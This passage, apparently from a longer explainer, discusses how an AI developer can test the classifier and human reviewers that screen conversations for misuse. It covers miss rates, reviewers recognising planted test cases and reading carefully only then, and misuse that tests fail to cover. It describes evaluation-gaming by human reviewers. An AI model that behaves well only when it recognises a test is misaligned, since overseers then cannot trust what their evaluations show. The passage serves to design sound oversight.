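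Tests that the developer places in the review queue measure only the reviewers, while tests that it enters as ordinary conversations measure the classifier too. In the earlier example, the queue tests would show a miss rate of about 10 percent, and the conversation tests would show the true rate for the whole chain, 14.5 percent.

Reviewers may also learn to recognise the tests. In the unfiltered queue, a reviewer sees fewer than two real cases of misuse a day, so if three or four tests were added, they would make up about two-thirds of the obvious violations. A reviewer could then read carefully only when something looked like a test. After a model has screened the queue, each reviewer sees dozens of real cases a day, and the tests blend in better. Reviewers can still spot invented conversations by their tidy wording or an account with no history, and they may warn each other about tests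 they have seen before. Using altered versions of real past cases helps, but it exposes users' messages to more people unless the developer removes the users' details.

The largest gap in these tests is misuse that the developer hasn't thought of. The 3/n rule applies only to cases like the ones in the test. If reviewers catch every familiar scam but miss half of a new kind that makes up 10 percent of real misuse, their true miss rate is 5 percent, yet they could pass any number of tests built from last year's scams. Tests also can't check reviewers' decisions on cases where the developer's own experts disagree, because those cases have no known right answer. And a reviewer who photographs users' conversations can still get every test case right.
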